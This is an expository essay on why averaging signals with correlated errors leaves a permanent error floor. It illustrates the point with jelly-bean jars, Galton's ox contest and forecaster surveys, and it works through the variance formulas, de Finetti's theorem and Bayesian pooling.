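# Why pooling positively correlated signals can leave a permanent error, however many there are

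## Signals, errors and what averaging promises

The average of many people's estimates of an unknown quantity is often closer to the truth than a typical member's estimate. The usual explanation for this "wisdom of crowds" is that some people guess too high and others too low, so in a large group their errors nearly cancel. Only errors that differ from person to person cancel in this way. People who read the same faulty report or look through the same distorting lens share part of their error, and averaging leaves that part unchanged. Adding more such estimates makes the average more precise but does not remove the shared error. Researchers have found this problem in panels of judges, elections, markets and recordings of brain cells, and much of the mathematics is the same in each case.

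In the 1980s Jack Treynor, a finance professor, showed 56 students a jar of 850 jelly beans and asked each to estimate the number. The average was 871, and only one student did better. Treynor then advised the class to allow for the air space at the top of the jar and for its plastic wall, which was thinner than glass. The average rose to 979.2, about 15 per cent too high. The economist Gary Smith retells the episode in Mind Matters' *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2020) and quotes Treynor's explanation that the cautions, though not meant to mislead, had caused "some shared error to creep into the estimates". With only one class, one jar and no control group, this explanation is a conjecture, though a natural one.

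An invented version of the case makes the terms easier to define. Guests at a party guess the number of beans in a jar that stands behind a curved pane of glass, and the pane makes the jar look larger or smaller than it is. The number of beans is the *state*, written θ: the unknown quantity that everyone is trying to learn. Each guest's private estimate is a *signal*. The signal of guest i is the state plus an error, and the error has two parts:

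xᵢ = θ + c + εᵢ

The *shared error* c comes from the pane and is the same for every guest. The *own error* εᵢ comes from guest i's eyesight and arithmetic and is independent of the other guests' own errors.

Suppose that the host repeats the party many times, each time with a new pane and new guests, and that the errors average out to zero over all the parties. The *variance* of an error is the average of its square, and the *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, is the error's typical size in beans. The shared error has variance κ², and each guest's own error has variance s². The *covariance* of two guests' errors is the average of their product. It is positive if the two tend to err on the same side, and here it equals κ², because the pane is the only thing the guests have in common. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the *correlation*,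 a number between −1 and 1. For these guests the *error correlation* ρ is κ²/(κ² + s²). Two errors are *independent* if knowing one changes none of the probabilities for the other, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns many signals into one estimate or decision, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote. A rule is *consistent* if its estimate converges to the true state as the number of signals grows, meaning that the chance of missing by more than any fixed margin, however small, falls to zero.

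Much of the research on crowds uses an easier test than consistency. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if some weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member drawn at random. When they re-analysed a sports-betting experiment, the bettors were biased and the crowd was not especially accurate, but it still beat the individuals. The guests behind the pane also pass this test, because averaging removes their own errors, which remain in a single guest's estimate. The average is still off by c.

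### The law of large numbers and its premises

The theorem behind cancellation is the law of large numbers, which Jacob Bernoulli first proved for yes-or-no outcomes in a book published in 1713. The basic modern version is that the average of independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean μ converges to μ. This limit equals the true state θ only if the signals are *unbiased*, meaning that their errors have mean zero.

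How fast the average improves takes only a few lines to work out. Let each of n signals have an error with mean zero and variance σ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Independence makes every covariance zero, so the n errors together have variance nσ². The average is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average = nσ²/n² = σ²/n

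The typical error of the average is therefore σ/√n, so 100 times as much data cuts it to a tenth. If a single guest is typically off by 200 beans, the average of 25 independent guesses is typically off by 40, and the average of 2,500 by 4. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, then shows that the average is consistent. The chance that it misses by more than a margin δ is at most σ²/(nδ²), which falls to zero as n grows. With 2,500 guests and a margin of 20 beans, that chance is at most 4 per cent.

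This calculation used independence only to remove the covariances. But there are n(n − 1) covariances and only n variances, so in a large group that step removes nearly all of the terms. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) states that in a panel of judges, uncorrelated errors average away as the panel grows, but if the errors are correlated, the variance of the average cannot fall below a fixed share of one judge's variance.

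The law of large numbers holds at any single party. The guests' signals behind one pane are independent draws from a distribution with mean θ + c, so their average converges to θ + c. Someone who observed only that party would call the guests biased, while someone who observed a thousand parties, each with its own pane, would call them unbiased with correlated errors. Both are right, because the shared error is a bias drawn at random once for the whole group. The spread of the guesses at one party gives a good estimate of s but no information about c, so close agreement among the guests is not evidence that the pane is clear.

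### Galton's ox and Condorcet's voters

Much of the optimism about crowds goes back to a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, and in *Vox Populi* (1907) he reported that the median of the 787 legible entries was 1207 lb, against a true weight of 1198 lb. He found the result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected. In *Ballot Box* (1907), a letter to *Nature* three weeks later, he gave the mean as 1197 lb.

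The mean guess was even more accurate than Galton knew. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found small errors when he checked the worksheets. The median was 1208 lb, and the ox weighed 1197 lb, which matches the mean of the guesses to the nearest pound. The guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 lb, so the independent benchmark σ/√n is about 2.2 lb, and the mean's error is consistent with it. The median, which Galton preferred, missed by 11 lb, several times the benchmark. The guesses spread further below the true weight than above it, and the median and mean of a skewed distribution generally differ.

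Galton remarked that oratory had not influenced the competitors, but they may not have guessed independently. A reader, F. H. Perry-Coste, wrote to *Nature* from Cornwall that most entrants in such contests were probably butchers and farmers, who compared notes afterwards and corrected their later estimates. Galton thought there had been many non-experts but admitted that he had no facts to test this. Shared training could have given the competitors a shared error or removed one. A single ox cannot show whether they had one, because it supplies only one draw of c.

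Averaging looks less successful when more cases are examined. In Akinaga, Kudo and Akai (2022), *Interaction between price and expectations in the jar-guessing experimental market*, 48 students in Kyoto guessed the number of balls in a jar of 384, for money. The mean and the median were too low in all nine rounds, though only the first round tests independent guesses, because the students traded with one another between guesses. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, suspect that people remember the ox-weighing contest because the average did well. They examined 15,455 forecasting contests among professional economists, with 35 entrants on average. The mean forecast was within 5 per cent of the truth in 58 per cent of contests, but its average error was 20 per cent, against about 22 per cent for an economist picked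 at random. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging 35 forecasts would have reduced the error from 22 per cent to roughly 4.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari attribute the shortfall to bias and keep the assumption of independence because the economists did not see one another's forecasts. This is a weak reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer that votes are independent because no voter affects another, since anything that acts on several voters at once also correlates them. The economists used much the same published statistics, and none could foresee a recession or an oil shock that began after the survey, so such a surprise would cause an error they all shared.

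Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the other reason for optimism in 1785, for groups that choose between two options. If each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability p, and p is above one half, then the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. It approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes converges to p, which is more than half. If p is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. As with the ox, independence is the premise most likely to fail, and it does fail when voters share evidence.

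### Correlated signals and correlated errors

The premise is that the errors are uncorrelated once the state is held fixed, because correlation that remains among them is the harmful kind. The signals themselves can be correlated, and signals about one state always are if they are any good. When the jar is fuller, every guest tends to write a larger number, and this common movement is what makes the guesses worth collecting.

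In two party games, guests guess how many beans are in a jar, and fair coin tosses determine both the number of beans and the errors in the guesses. In both games, a separate toss for each guest adds 50 beans to their guess or subtracts 50. In the clear-pane game, one toss decides whether the jar holds 800 or 900 beans. In the distorting-pane game, one toss decides whether it holds 810 or 890, and another decides whether the pane adds 30 beans to everybody's guess or subtracts 30.

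| | Clear pane | Distorting pane |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the state | 50² = 2,500 | 40² = 1,600 |
| Variance due to the shared error | 0 | 30² = 900 |
| Variance due to the own error | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Correlation between two guests' signals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between their errors, state fixed | 0 | 0.26 |
| Error of the average of very many guesses | 0 | 30 beans |

In either game, two guests' signals have variance 5,000 and covariance 2,500, so their correlation is 0.5. An analyst who computed only the correlation between guesses could not tell the games apart, even though a large crowd finds the exact number in one and never does in the other. To tell them apart, the analyst has to open some of the jars, subtract the true counts from the guesses, and correlate the errors.

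*Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, makes the same distinction for votes. Jurors' chances of being right are linked through the state itself, because guilt may be easier to recognise than innocence. Holding the state fixed removes that link but not the others, such as the friendly expression all the jurors see on the defendant's face and the overheated room they all sit in. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) therefore assumes independence only once the description of the situation includes shared evidence, shared deliberation and any other common influence. In the distorting-pane game, this means fixing c along with θ. The guests' remaining errors are then independent, but their average guess is still 30 beans out.

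### Two ways in which a large group can fail

A permanent error can mean that the pooled signals do not contain the answer, or that they contain it but the group fails to extract it. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, as the distorting-pane game shows. With very many guests, the average settles on 780, 840, 860 or 920, and each of these can arise in only one way. A guest who knows the rules and sees an average of 840 can therefore work out that the jar holds 810 beans and the pane adds 30. The pooled guesses contain the answer, but plain averaging still leaves an error of 30 beans.

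If the two possible jars instead hold 820 and 880 beans and nothing else changes, the average settles on 850 half the time. That average could come from 820 beans seen through an enlarging pane or 880 seen through a shrinking one. The spread of individual guesses is the same in both cases, so no rule can tell them apart, even with a million more guests behind the same pane. One guest looking from the other side of the jar would help.

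A group can also miss the answer when nobody has made a mistake. Someone rolls a die and tells one person only that the result is odd, and another only that it is above three. Their best guesses are 3 and 5, the averages of the numbers each still thinks possible. The mean of the two guesses is 4, which the first person knows is wrong, although the two facts together show that the result is 5. Adding a thousand more people with each fact would still give an average of 4, because a best guess doesn't convey everything a person knows.

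The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar pair of cases. If a jury's total evidence is inconclusive, even an unlimited number of jurors who read it perfectly will sometimes convict the wrong person. When mathematicians vote on a conjecture, logic has already settled the answer, but a majority can still get it wrong because the facts are hard to see. Which failure the mathematicians illustrate depends on whether one takes the pool to be their axioms, which contain the answer, or a tally of their votes, which may not.

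## Why the error of an average stops falling when errors are shared

The guests behind one pane give signals of the form xᵢ = θ + c + εᵢ. Averaging n of these signals leaves θ and c unchanged, because both are the same in every signal, so the error of the average is

mean − θ = c + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)/n

The own errors are independent with variance s², so their average has variance s²/n. The shared error has variance κ² whether there are ten guests or ten million. The pane has no connection with anyone's eyesight, so the two parts are independent of each other and their variances add:

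Var(mean − θ) = κ² + s²/n

Let σ² = κ² + s² be the variance of one guest's whole error. The error correlation ρ is κ²/σ², so κ² = ρσ² and s² = (1 − ρ)σ², and the formula becomes

Var(mean − θ) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term contains n. As the crowd grows it shrinks to zero and leaves the *floor*, ρσ², which is just κ² again.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive the same formula without splitting the error into parts. They suppose that every forecaster's error has variance σ² and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors then includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², which were zero under independence. Dividing this total by n² gives (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which is the formula above rearranged. They add that equal correlations arise when one common factor moves every forecaster's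 error equally, as the pane does, and the rest of each error has the same variance.

The table takes σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1.

| Signals averaged | Error variance if independent | Error variance with ρ = 0.1 | Typical error with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.330 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1009 | 0.318 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.316 |

Increasing the number of signals from 100 to 1,000 cuts the typical error by less than 4 per cent, compared with 68 per cent if the errors were independent.

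Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few signals. Adding one more signal to a group of n lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/[n(n + 1)], so ten signals remove 90 per cent of the variance that averaging can remove. The correlation ρ changes the total that can be removed, but not this percentage. Diebold and colleagues point out that the eleventh forecaster brings only 1.8 per cent of the improvement that the second brought.

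### The effective number of sources

The *effective number of sources* is the number m of independent signals that would be as accurate as the n correlated ones in hand. The average of m independent signals has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] and solving for m gives

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As the number of signals n grows, the equivalent number of independent signals m approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two signals' errors. With ρ = 0.1, ten signals are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. No number of signals is worth more than ten. With ρ = 0.5, the limit is two.

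The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". In the distorting-pane game ρ is 0.26, so an unlimited crowd has the same mean squared error as 3.8 independent guests. They match only in mean squared error, since the large crowd is always 30 beans out, while four independent guests would sometimes land very near the truth.

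Professional forecasts show how low the limit can be in practice. Diebold and colleagues estimated ρ using 1968 to 2023 data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that now has about 40 participants. Their estimates were 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. At those values, averaging the whole panel reduces mean squared error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters of growth, or between 1.5 and 1.7 of inflation. Averaging five forecasts of the next quarter's growth left 84 per cent of a single forecaster's mean squared error, and averaging fifteen left 82 per cent. For inflation the figures were 66 and 61 per cent.

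The growth figures roughly agree with the contests Siqueira Neto and Fontanari examined, where averaging the forecasts of about 35 economists reduced the error from 22 per cent to 20. If we treat those percentages as standard deviations, which is only an approximation, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.8.

The formula fits the survey almost perfectly, but this is not evidence that all pairs of forecasters are equally correlated. Diebold and colleagues prove that the squared error, averaged over every possible group of k forecasters from a panel, follows this formula for any pattern of covariances. In that case, σ² is the average variance and ρσ² is the average covariance between two different forecasters' errors. Formal tests rejected equal correlation for both growth and inflation. The estimates therefore describe groups picked at random from the existing panel. Extending them to a panel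 of ten thousand assumes that the new members' errors would be as correlated as those of the present members.

The formula needs the correlation between judges' errors, which can differ from the correlation between their forecasts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in each year from 1965 to 1978. The forecasts of two judges had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the 13 worth 1.6 independent judges if their errors were equally correlated. But the correlation between forecasts also reflects real changes in sales from year to year. The errors were probably less correlated, in which case the panel was worth more than 1.6 judges.

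### What happens to the law of large numbers

The law of large numbers assumes that signals are independent. Signals with a shared error are not, so a permanent error in their average does not contradict the theorem.

If c is held fixed, the premise holds again and the average converges to θ + c, as it does at a single party. As more signals are added, the chance that the average misses θ by more than δ approaches the chance that the shared error is larger than δ in either direction. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a normally distributed shared error, the average of an unlimited number of signals misses θ by more than 0.1 about 75 per cent of the time.

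*Exchangeability and a Model of Biological Evolution* (Haddad, 2024) gives a small example with the same structure. Someone has two coins in a pocket, a fair one and one that lands heads two times in three, picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. Before the pick, the probability of heads on any given toss is 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3. The share of heads converges to 1/2 or 2/3, depending on the coin. The correlation between any two tosses is only 1/35, but that is enough to prevent convergence to 7/12. However many times the chosen coin is tossed, the share of heads estimates 7/12 no more accurately than it would after 35 tosses with a new random pick from the two coins before each one.

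*An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays* (2025) proves the general result, a conditional law of large numbers, on the way to another theorem. If signals are independent and identically distributed given some shared information, their average converges with probability 1 to the expected value of one signal given that information. For the guests, the shared information is θ and c, so the average converges to θ + c.

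### De Finetti's theorem

So far we have assumed a shared error, but real crowds seldom have a visible source for one. A theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti first proved in 1929 shows that something like the shared error c appears under a much weaker condition.

Signals are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution does not change when the agents are reordered. This is a reasonable assumption when an observer knows nothing that distinguishes one guest from another. Independent signals from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are the guesses behind the pane and the tosses of the coin from the pocket. According to de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a probability distribution were first picked at random and all the signals were then drawn independently from it. De Finetti's first version covered yes-or-no signals, and Edwin Hewitt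 and Leonard Savage extended it to very general ones in 1955. *De Finetti's Theorem and Related Results for Infinite Weighted Exchangeable Sequences* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) gives the theorem and its history.

By the ordinary law of large numbers, the average converges to the mean, M, of whichever distribution the first step picked. Kirsch and Kriecherbauer (2018), in *Random matrices with exchangeable entries*, stress that, unlike in the classical case, M is generally a random variable rather than a fixed number.

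The variance of M has a simple value, which O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, derives in a few lines. Once the first step is complete, two signals xᵢ and xⱼ are independent and each has mean M, so the expected value of their product is M². Averaging over the first step gives E[xᵢxⱼ] = E[M²], where E stands for the expected value. Each signal's overall expected value is E[M]. The covariance is therefore

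Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[M²] − (E[M])² = Var(M)

As the number of signals grows, their average approaches a limit whose variance equals the covariance of any two signals. The covariance of the raw signals includes variation in the state itself. In the distorting-pane game it is 2,500, of which 1,600 comes from the beans and 900 from the pane. The covariance of the errors xᵢ − θ leaves out the variation in the state, so it gives the floor, the error variance that remains however many signals are averaged. If the errors are exchangeable and have mean zero, the average is consistent as the crowd grows if and only if any two members' errors have zero covariance.

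A variance cannot be negative, so no two members of an infinite exchangeable crowd can have negatively correlated errors, though members of a small group can. Barber and colleagues give the example of two signals that are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1). They are exchangeable, but no two-step procedure of de Finetti's kind produces them, because it would sometimes produce (1, 1). In the equal-correlation formula, the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ cannot fall below zero, so ρ cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), and this bound approaches zero as n grows.

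The error of an average has a floor only if the signals covary, and signals can depend on one another without covarying. O'Neill describes an exchangeable sequence of normal signals, all with mean zero, whose common variance is unknown. The signals are dependent, because a few extreme values make further extreme values more likely, but they are uncorrelated. Poor lighting would have this effect if it spread the guests' guesses more widely without pushing them up or down. The average would need more guests to reach a given accuracy, but it could still reach it.

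De Finetti's theorem doesn't identify what the members share, or even require that one outside cause acted on them all. Haddad analyses an urn that George Pólya made famous. It begins with, say, one black and one white marble, and whoever draws a marble returns it and adds another of the same colour. The draws are linked only because early ones affect later ones. Yet they are exchangeable: any particular order of one white and two black marbles has probability 1/12. The share of black marbles converges to a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two draws have a correlation of 1/3, so the entire sequence is worth at most three independent draws. In the same way, people who each repeat the verdict of a randomly chosen predecessor can end up with a permanent collective error even though they never saw the same faulty report.

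Common causes, like the jurors' overheated room, are the more usual explanation. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to one another. The advisers still read the same published evidence, which may make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret it using the same theories. In the terms used here, c is the combined effect of all such influences.

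Splitting a crowd in two does not expose a shared error. Haddad proves, for yes-or-no signals, that the average over any infinite subset of an exchangeable sequence has the same limit as the average over the whole sequence. The average guesses of the odd-numbered and even-numbered guests will therefore agree almost exactly, and both will be wrong by c. Discarding early signals does not help either. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Lacunary/Hereditary Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) uses the fact that exchangeable signals become independent given the *tail* of the sequence, which is the information that remains however many of the first signals one discards. The pane's distortion is part of the tail because it affects the millionth guess as much as the first.

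### What a Bayesian can still learn

An observer who knows about the pane can improve on the average. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, merges all the available information into a single probability distribution and treats dependence between the sources as important. Bayes' rule does this by combining the signals with a *prior*, the distribution describing what the observer believes about θ before seeing them.

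Suppose that the prior is normal with variance τ², and that c and the own errors are normal too, with known variances. The only feature of the signals that then bears on θ is their average, which equals θ plus an error of variance κ² + s²/n. Normal sources combine by adding their *precisions*, where precision is one divided by the variance. The variance that remains after the observer has seen the signals, called the posterior variance, therefore satisfies

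1/(posterior variance) = 1/τ² + 1/(κ² + s²/n)

As n grows, s²/n vanishes and the posterior variance approaches

τ²κ²/(τ² + κ²)

This limit is smaller than both τ² and κ², so the crowd and the prior each reduce the error. It is zero only if there is no shared error (κ² = 0) or the observer already knew the answer (τ² = 0). If the observer has almost no prior knowledge, τ² is very large and the limit is close to κ², the floor for the plain average.

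An observer expects a jar to hold 850 beans, with a standard deviation of 40. The pane adds the same error to every guess, with a standard deviation of 30, and each guest adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 50. The variances are those of the distorting-pane game, but normal distributions replace the coin tosses. One guess lowers the observer's standard deviation from 40 beans to 33, ten guesses lower it to 26, and an unlimited number lower it to 24. If the average of unlimited guesses is 840, the observer's best estimate is 843.6, because the average gets a weight of 1,600/2,500, or 64 per cent, and the prior mean of 850 gets the rest.

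In the coin-toss game, we could infer from an average of 840 that the jar held exactly 810 beans. With normal distributions we can't, because any number of beans could have produced that average with a suitable pane. The pooled signals don't determine the number of beans, so a different aggregation rule would not remove the remaining error of 24 beans. The formula depends only on variances, and for other distributions it gives the error of the best weighted sum of the average and the prior mean. A different kind of rule can sometimes do much better, as in the coin-toss game.

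Psychologists reached the same limit from another direction. Broomell and Budescu restate a formula that Robin Hogarth published in 1978 for the correlation between the truth and the average of J judgments. If a single judgment has correlation r with the truth and two judgments have correlation q with each other, the average has correlation

r√J/√[1 + (J − 1)q]

which approaches r/√q. Here q is the correlation between the judgments themselves, so nobody has to separate errors from signals first. In both of the party games q is 0.5, but r is 0.71 with the clear pane and 0.57 with the distorting one. The limits are 1 and 0.8. Squaring 0.8 gives 0.64, which is again the share of the variation in the number of beans that the crowd's average can account for.

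### The cost of assuming independence

Economists and psychologists call it *correlation neglect* when someone treats correlated signals as independent. That person may compute the same average as a careful analyst but will be far too confident in it.

In the table's case of 1,000 signals with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1, an analyst who assumes independence reports a standard error (the typical error of the average) of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The true standard error is √0.1009, or about 0.32, ten times as large. The analyst's 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 reported standard errors, or 0.062, on each side of the average, which is only 0.195 of a true standard error. If the errors are normal, this interval contains the true value about 15 per cent of the time, rather than 95 per cent.

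If an analyst treats the signals as independent, adding more of them makes the reported interval less reliable, because the interval keeps shrinking while the real error stays near 0.32. The nominal 95 per cent interval covers the truth 84 per cent of the time with 10 signals, 45 per cent with 100, 15 per cent with 1,000 and 5 per cent with 10,000. For n signals with correlation ρ, the true variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the reported variance, so with 1,000 signals even a correlation of 0.01 makes it eleven times as large and reduces the coverage to 45 per cent.

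A Bayesian who ignores the correlation is also overconfident. With a prior variance of 1, treating the 1,000 signals as independent gives a posterior variance of 0.001 instead of the correct 0.092. The prior then gets a weight of 0.1 per cent instead of about 9 per cent.

The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the 1,000 signals, because their spread reflects s alone. An interval built from that spread is a valid 95 per cent interval for θ + c rather than θ. To learn κ, the analyst has to open jars. Each jar with its own pane supplies one draw of c, so ten jars with a hundred guests each give far more information about κ than one jar with a thousand.

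## Which additional data still reduce the error

The floor ρσ² assumes that all pairs of errors are equally correlated. In most crowds, some pairs are much more correlated than others. Two butchers at the Plymouth show may have trained in the same shop, while a butcher and a clerk may have had nothing in common. Whether more guesses help then depends on the average correlation across pairs.

Let eᵢ = xᵢ − θ be agent i's whole error, with mean zero. Draw a square table with one row and one column for each agent, and enter the covariance of eᵢ and eⱼ where row i meets column j. The diagonal holds the variances. The total of the table is the variance of the summed errors, and averaging divides it by n²:

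Var(mean) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The table has n² entries, so the variance of the average is the mean of the whole table, the *average covariance*. This holds for any pattern of correlation.

If no agent's variance exceeds a fixed limit v, the n diagonal entries of the covariance matrix add at most v/n to the variance of the average, a contribution that vanishes as n grows. The variance of the average therefore falls to zero exactly when the mean of the off-diagonal entries does. In that case the average is consistent, because by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that it misses θ by more than δ is at most its variance divided by δ².

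The converse needs one more assumption. Suppose that no error can exceed some size B, as when nobody would ever guess more than a million beans. The average's error cannot exceed B either. Its square is at most δ² when the average lands within δ of the truth and at most B² otherwise, so

average covariance ≤ δ² + B² × (chance of missing by more than δ)

If the average is consistent, the last term goes to zero for every δ, however small, so the average covariance must also go to zero. For bounded signals, the average is therefore consistent if and only if the average covariance goes to zero.

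When signals are unbounded, an average covariance that falls to zero is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Suppose that, with probability 1/n, a host with n guests puts up a pane that shifts every guess by √n beans, up or down with equal probability, and otherwise puts up a clear one. The shared error has variance 1 at every crowd size, so the average covariance never falls below 1. But the average is consistent, because the chance of any shift falls to zero as n grows. With a million guests, the pane shifts every guess by 1,000 beans at about one party in a million. An analyst who cares about rare large misses should still go by the variance.

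### Groups, chains and slowly fading correlation

When one pane stands in front of everybody, every entry off the diagonal is κ², and so is the floor. If the guests instead sit in K groups of m, each group behind its own pane, errors in different groups are independent. Only the K square blocks along the diagonal of the table hold anything but zeros, and they cover 1/K of it. Each group's average has the variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] from the equal-correlation formula, and averaging K independent groups divides it by K:

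Var(mean) = (σ²/K)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Enlarging the groups can lower the bracket no further than ρ, so the variance approaches zero only as the number of groups grows. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.101 for a thousand guests in one group, 0.0109 if they are split equally into ten groups, and 0.0019 if they are split into a hundred.

Adding new groups does not remove the error floor of a simple average if one group keeps growing in proportion to the total. When groups differ in size, the variance of the average is ρσ² times the sum of the squared group shares, plus (1 − ρ)σ²/n. If half of all signals always come from the same group, that group alone leaves a floor of ρσ²/4, however many other groups are added. The floor disappears only if the largest group's share shrinks to zero. The signals still contain enough information to remove the floor, which can be done by averaging the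 groups' averages with equal weight for each group.

Correlation can also fade with distance. Imagine a very long shop window whose thickness varies gradually, with guests standing in a row and looking through it at one jar. Neighbours see almost the same distortion and distant guests see unrelated ones. Suppose that two guests d places apart have covariance σ²rᵈ, where r lies between 0 and 1. One row of the table then adds up to at most

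σ²(1 + 2r + 2r² + …) = σ²(1 + r)/(1 − r)

This total does not grow with the crowd, so dividing it by n gives a variance of about (σ²/n)(1 + r)/(1 − r), which falls in proportion to 1/n. With r = 0.9, (1 + r)/(1 − r) is 19, so the crowd needs about 19 times as many guests as an independent one to reach the same variance, but its error still approaches zero as guests are added.

Adding guests keeps reducing the error towards zero only if the row gets longer. If more guests squeeze in front of the same ten metres of glass, neighbours stand closer together, r rises towards 1, and the average settles on θ plus the mean distortion of those ten metres.

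Correlation may fade more slowly than this. Let two guests d places apart have covariance aσ²d^(−β), where a is a positive constant and β lies between 0 and 1. The total of a row now grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−β). But it grows more slowly than n, so the average covariance still vanishes:

Var(mean) ≈ 2aσ²n^(−β)/[(1 − β)(2 − β)]

Halving the typical error takes 4^(1/β) times as much data. Independent signals need four times as much, signals with β = 0.5 need sixteen times as much, and signals with β = 0.1 need about a million times as much. At β = 0.1 the average is still consistent, but no practical amount of data would show it.

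The table gives the effective number of sources for each pattern. In the slowly fading pattern a and β are both 0.5.

| Pattern of correlation | 100 signals | 1,000 signals | 100,000 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, ρ = 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Groups of ten, ρ = 0.1 within each | 53 | 526 | 52,632 |
| Chain, r = 0.9 | 5.8 | 53 | 5,264 |
| Slowly fading | 7.8 | 24 | 237 |

With 100 signals, the chain is worse than the single group because its neighbours are so strongly correlated, but with 100,000 it is more than 500 times better. So you can't tell much from a small crowd's accuracy, or from the size of the typical correlation, about whether a larger crowd would do better. That depends on how many other agents each agent is correlated with, and whether their share of the crowd shrinks as the crowd grows.

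### What to collect next

Someone who already has n signals and can afford one more needs to know what the newcomer adds. Let V be the variance of the present average, v the variance of the newcomer's error, and C the covariance between the newcomer's error and the error of the present average. The variance of the new average is

(n²V + 2nC + v)/(n + 1)²

With ten guests behind one pane, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the variance of their average is V = 0.19. An eleventh guest behind the same pane lowers it to 0.182, while an equally accurate guest who sees the jar from the other side lowers it to 0.165. The outsider would help as much as the eleventh insider even with three times the variance. After a thousand guests behind the pane, an outsider with 201 times an insider's variance would still help as much as another insider, though by then neither helps much. A new guest can also increase the variance.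 If the pane distorts the eleventh guest's estimate twice as strongly as the others', so that the guest's error is 2c + ε, the variance rises from 0.19 to 0.201.

The most helpful judge to add may be one whose errors are negatively correlated with the others' errors. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that the best addition is the judge who differs most from the rest, and they compare this to hedging a financial portfolio with an asset that does well when the others do badly. Their framework also shows when a less skilled judge with unusual errors helps more than a skilled one whose errors resemble the others'.

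Another answer from the same person reduces less of the error than an answer from a new person. Part of a guest's own error, such as a habit of undercounting in round jars, stays the same from one answer to the next, and part changes. Let w be the variance of the part that changes. If n guests behind one pane each give R separate answers, and the changing parts are independent, then

Var(mean) = κ² + (s² − w)/n + w/(nR)

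Asking the same guests again reduces only the last term. Suppose that w is 1,000 for the distorting pane, where κ² = 900 and s² = 2,500. One guest who answers once is typically off by 58 beans, and the average of unlimited answers from that guest is typically off by 49. The average of one answer each from two guests is typically off by 46. In general, adding a second guest reduces the error more than getting unlimited answers from the first whenever less than half of a guest's own variance changes between answers.

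A new occasion helps if the host changes the pane and keeps the jar. Each new pane then gives an independent draw of the shared error, so averaging over K panes divides its variance κ² by K. If the same guests return each time, their lasting personal errors return too, and adding panes does not reduce that part of the error. If the host also changes the jar, the new guesses give no information about the number of beans in the old one. The table shows which parts of the error each kind of data averages away.

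| Additional data about the same jar | Shared error | Lasting own error | Changing own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer from the same guest, same pane | No | No | Yes |
| New guests, same pane | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same guests, new pane | Yes | No | Yes |
| New guests, new pane | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New panes usually cost more than new guests, and so do new cities, laboratories or newspapers. Suppose that opening a group costs A and each member costs b. A budget of T then pays for K = T/(A + bm) groups of m members, and the variance becomes

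(σ²/T)(A + bm)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

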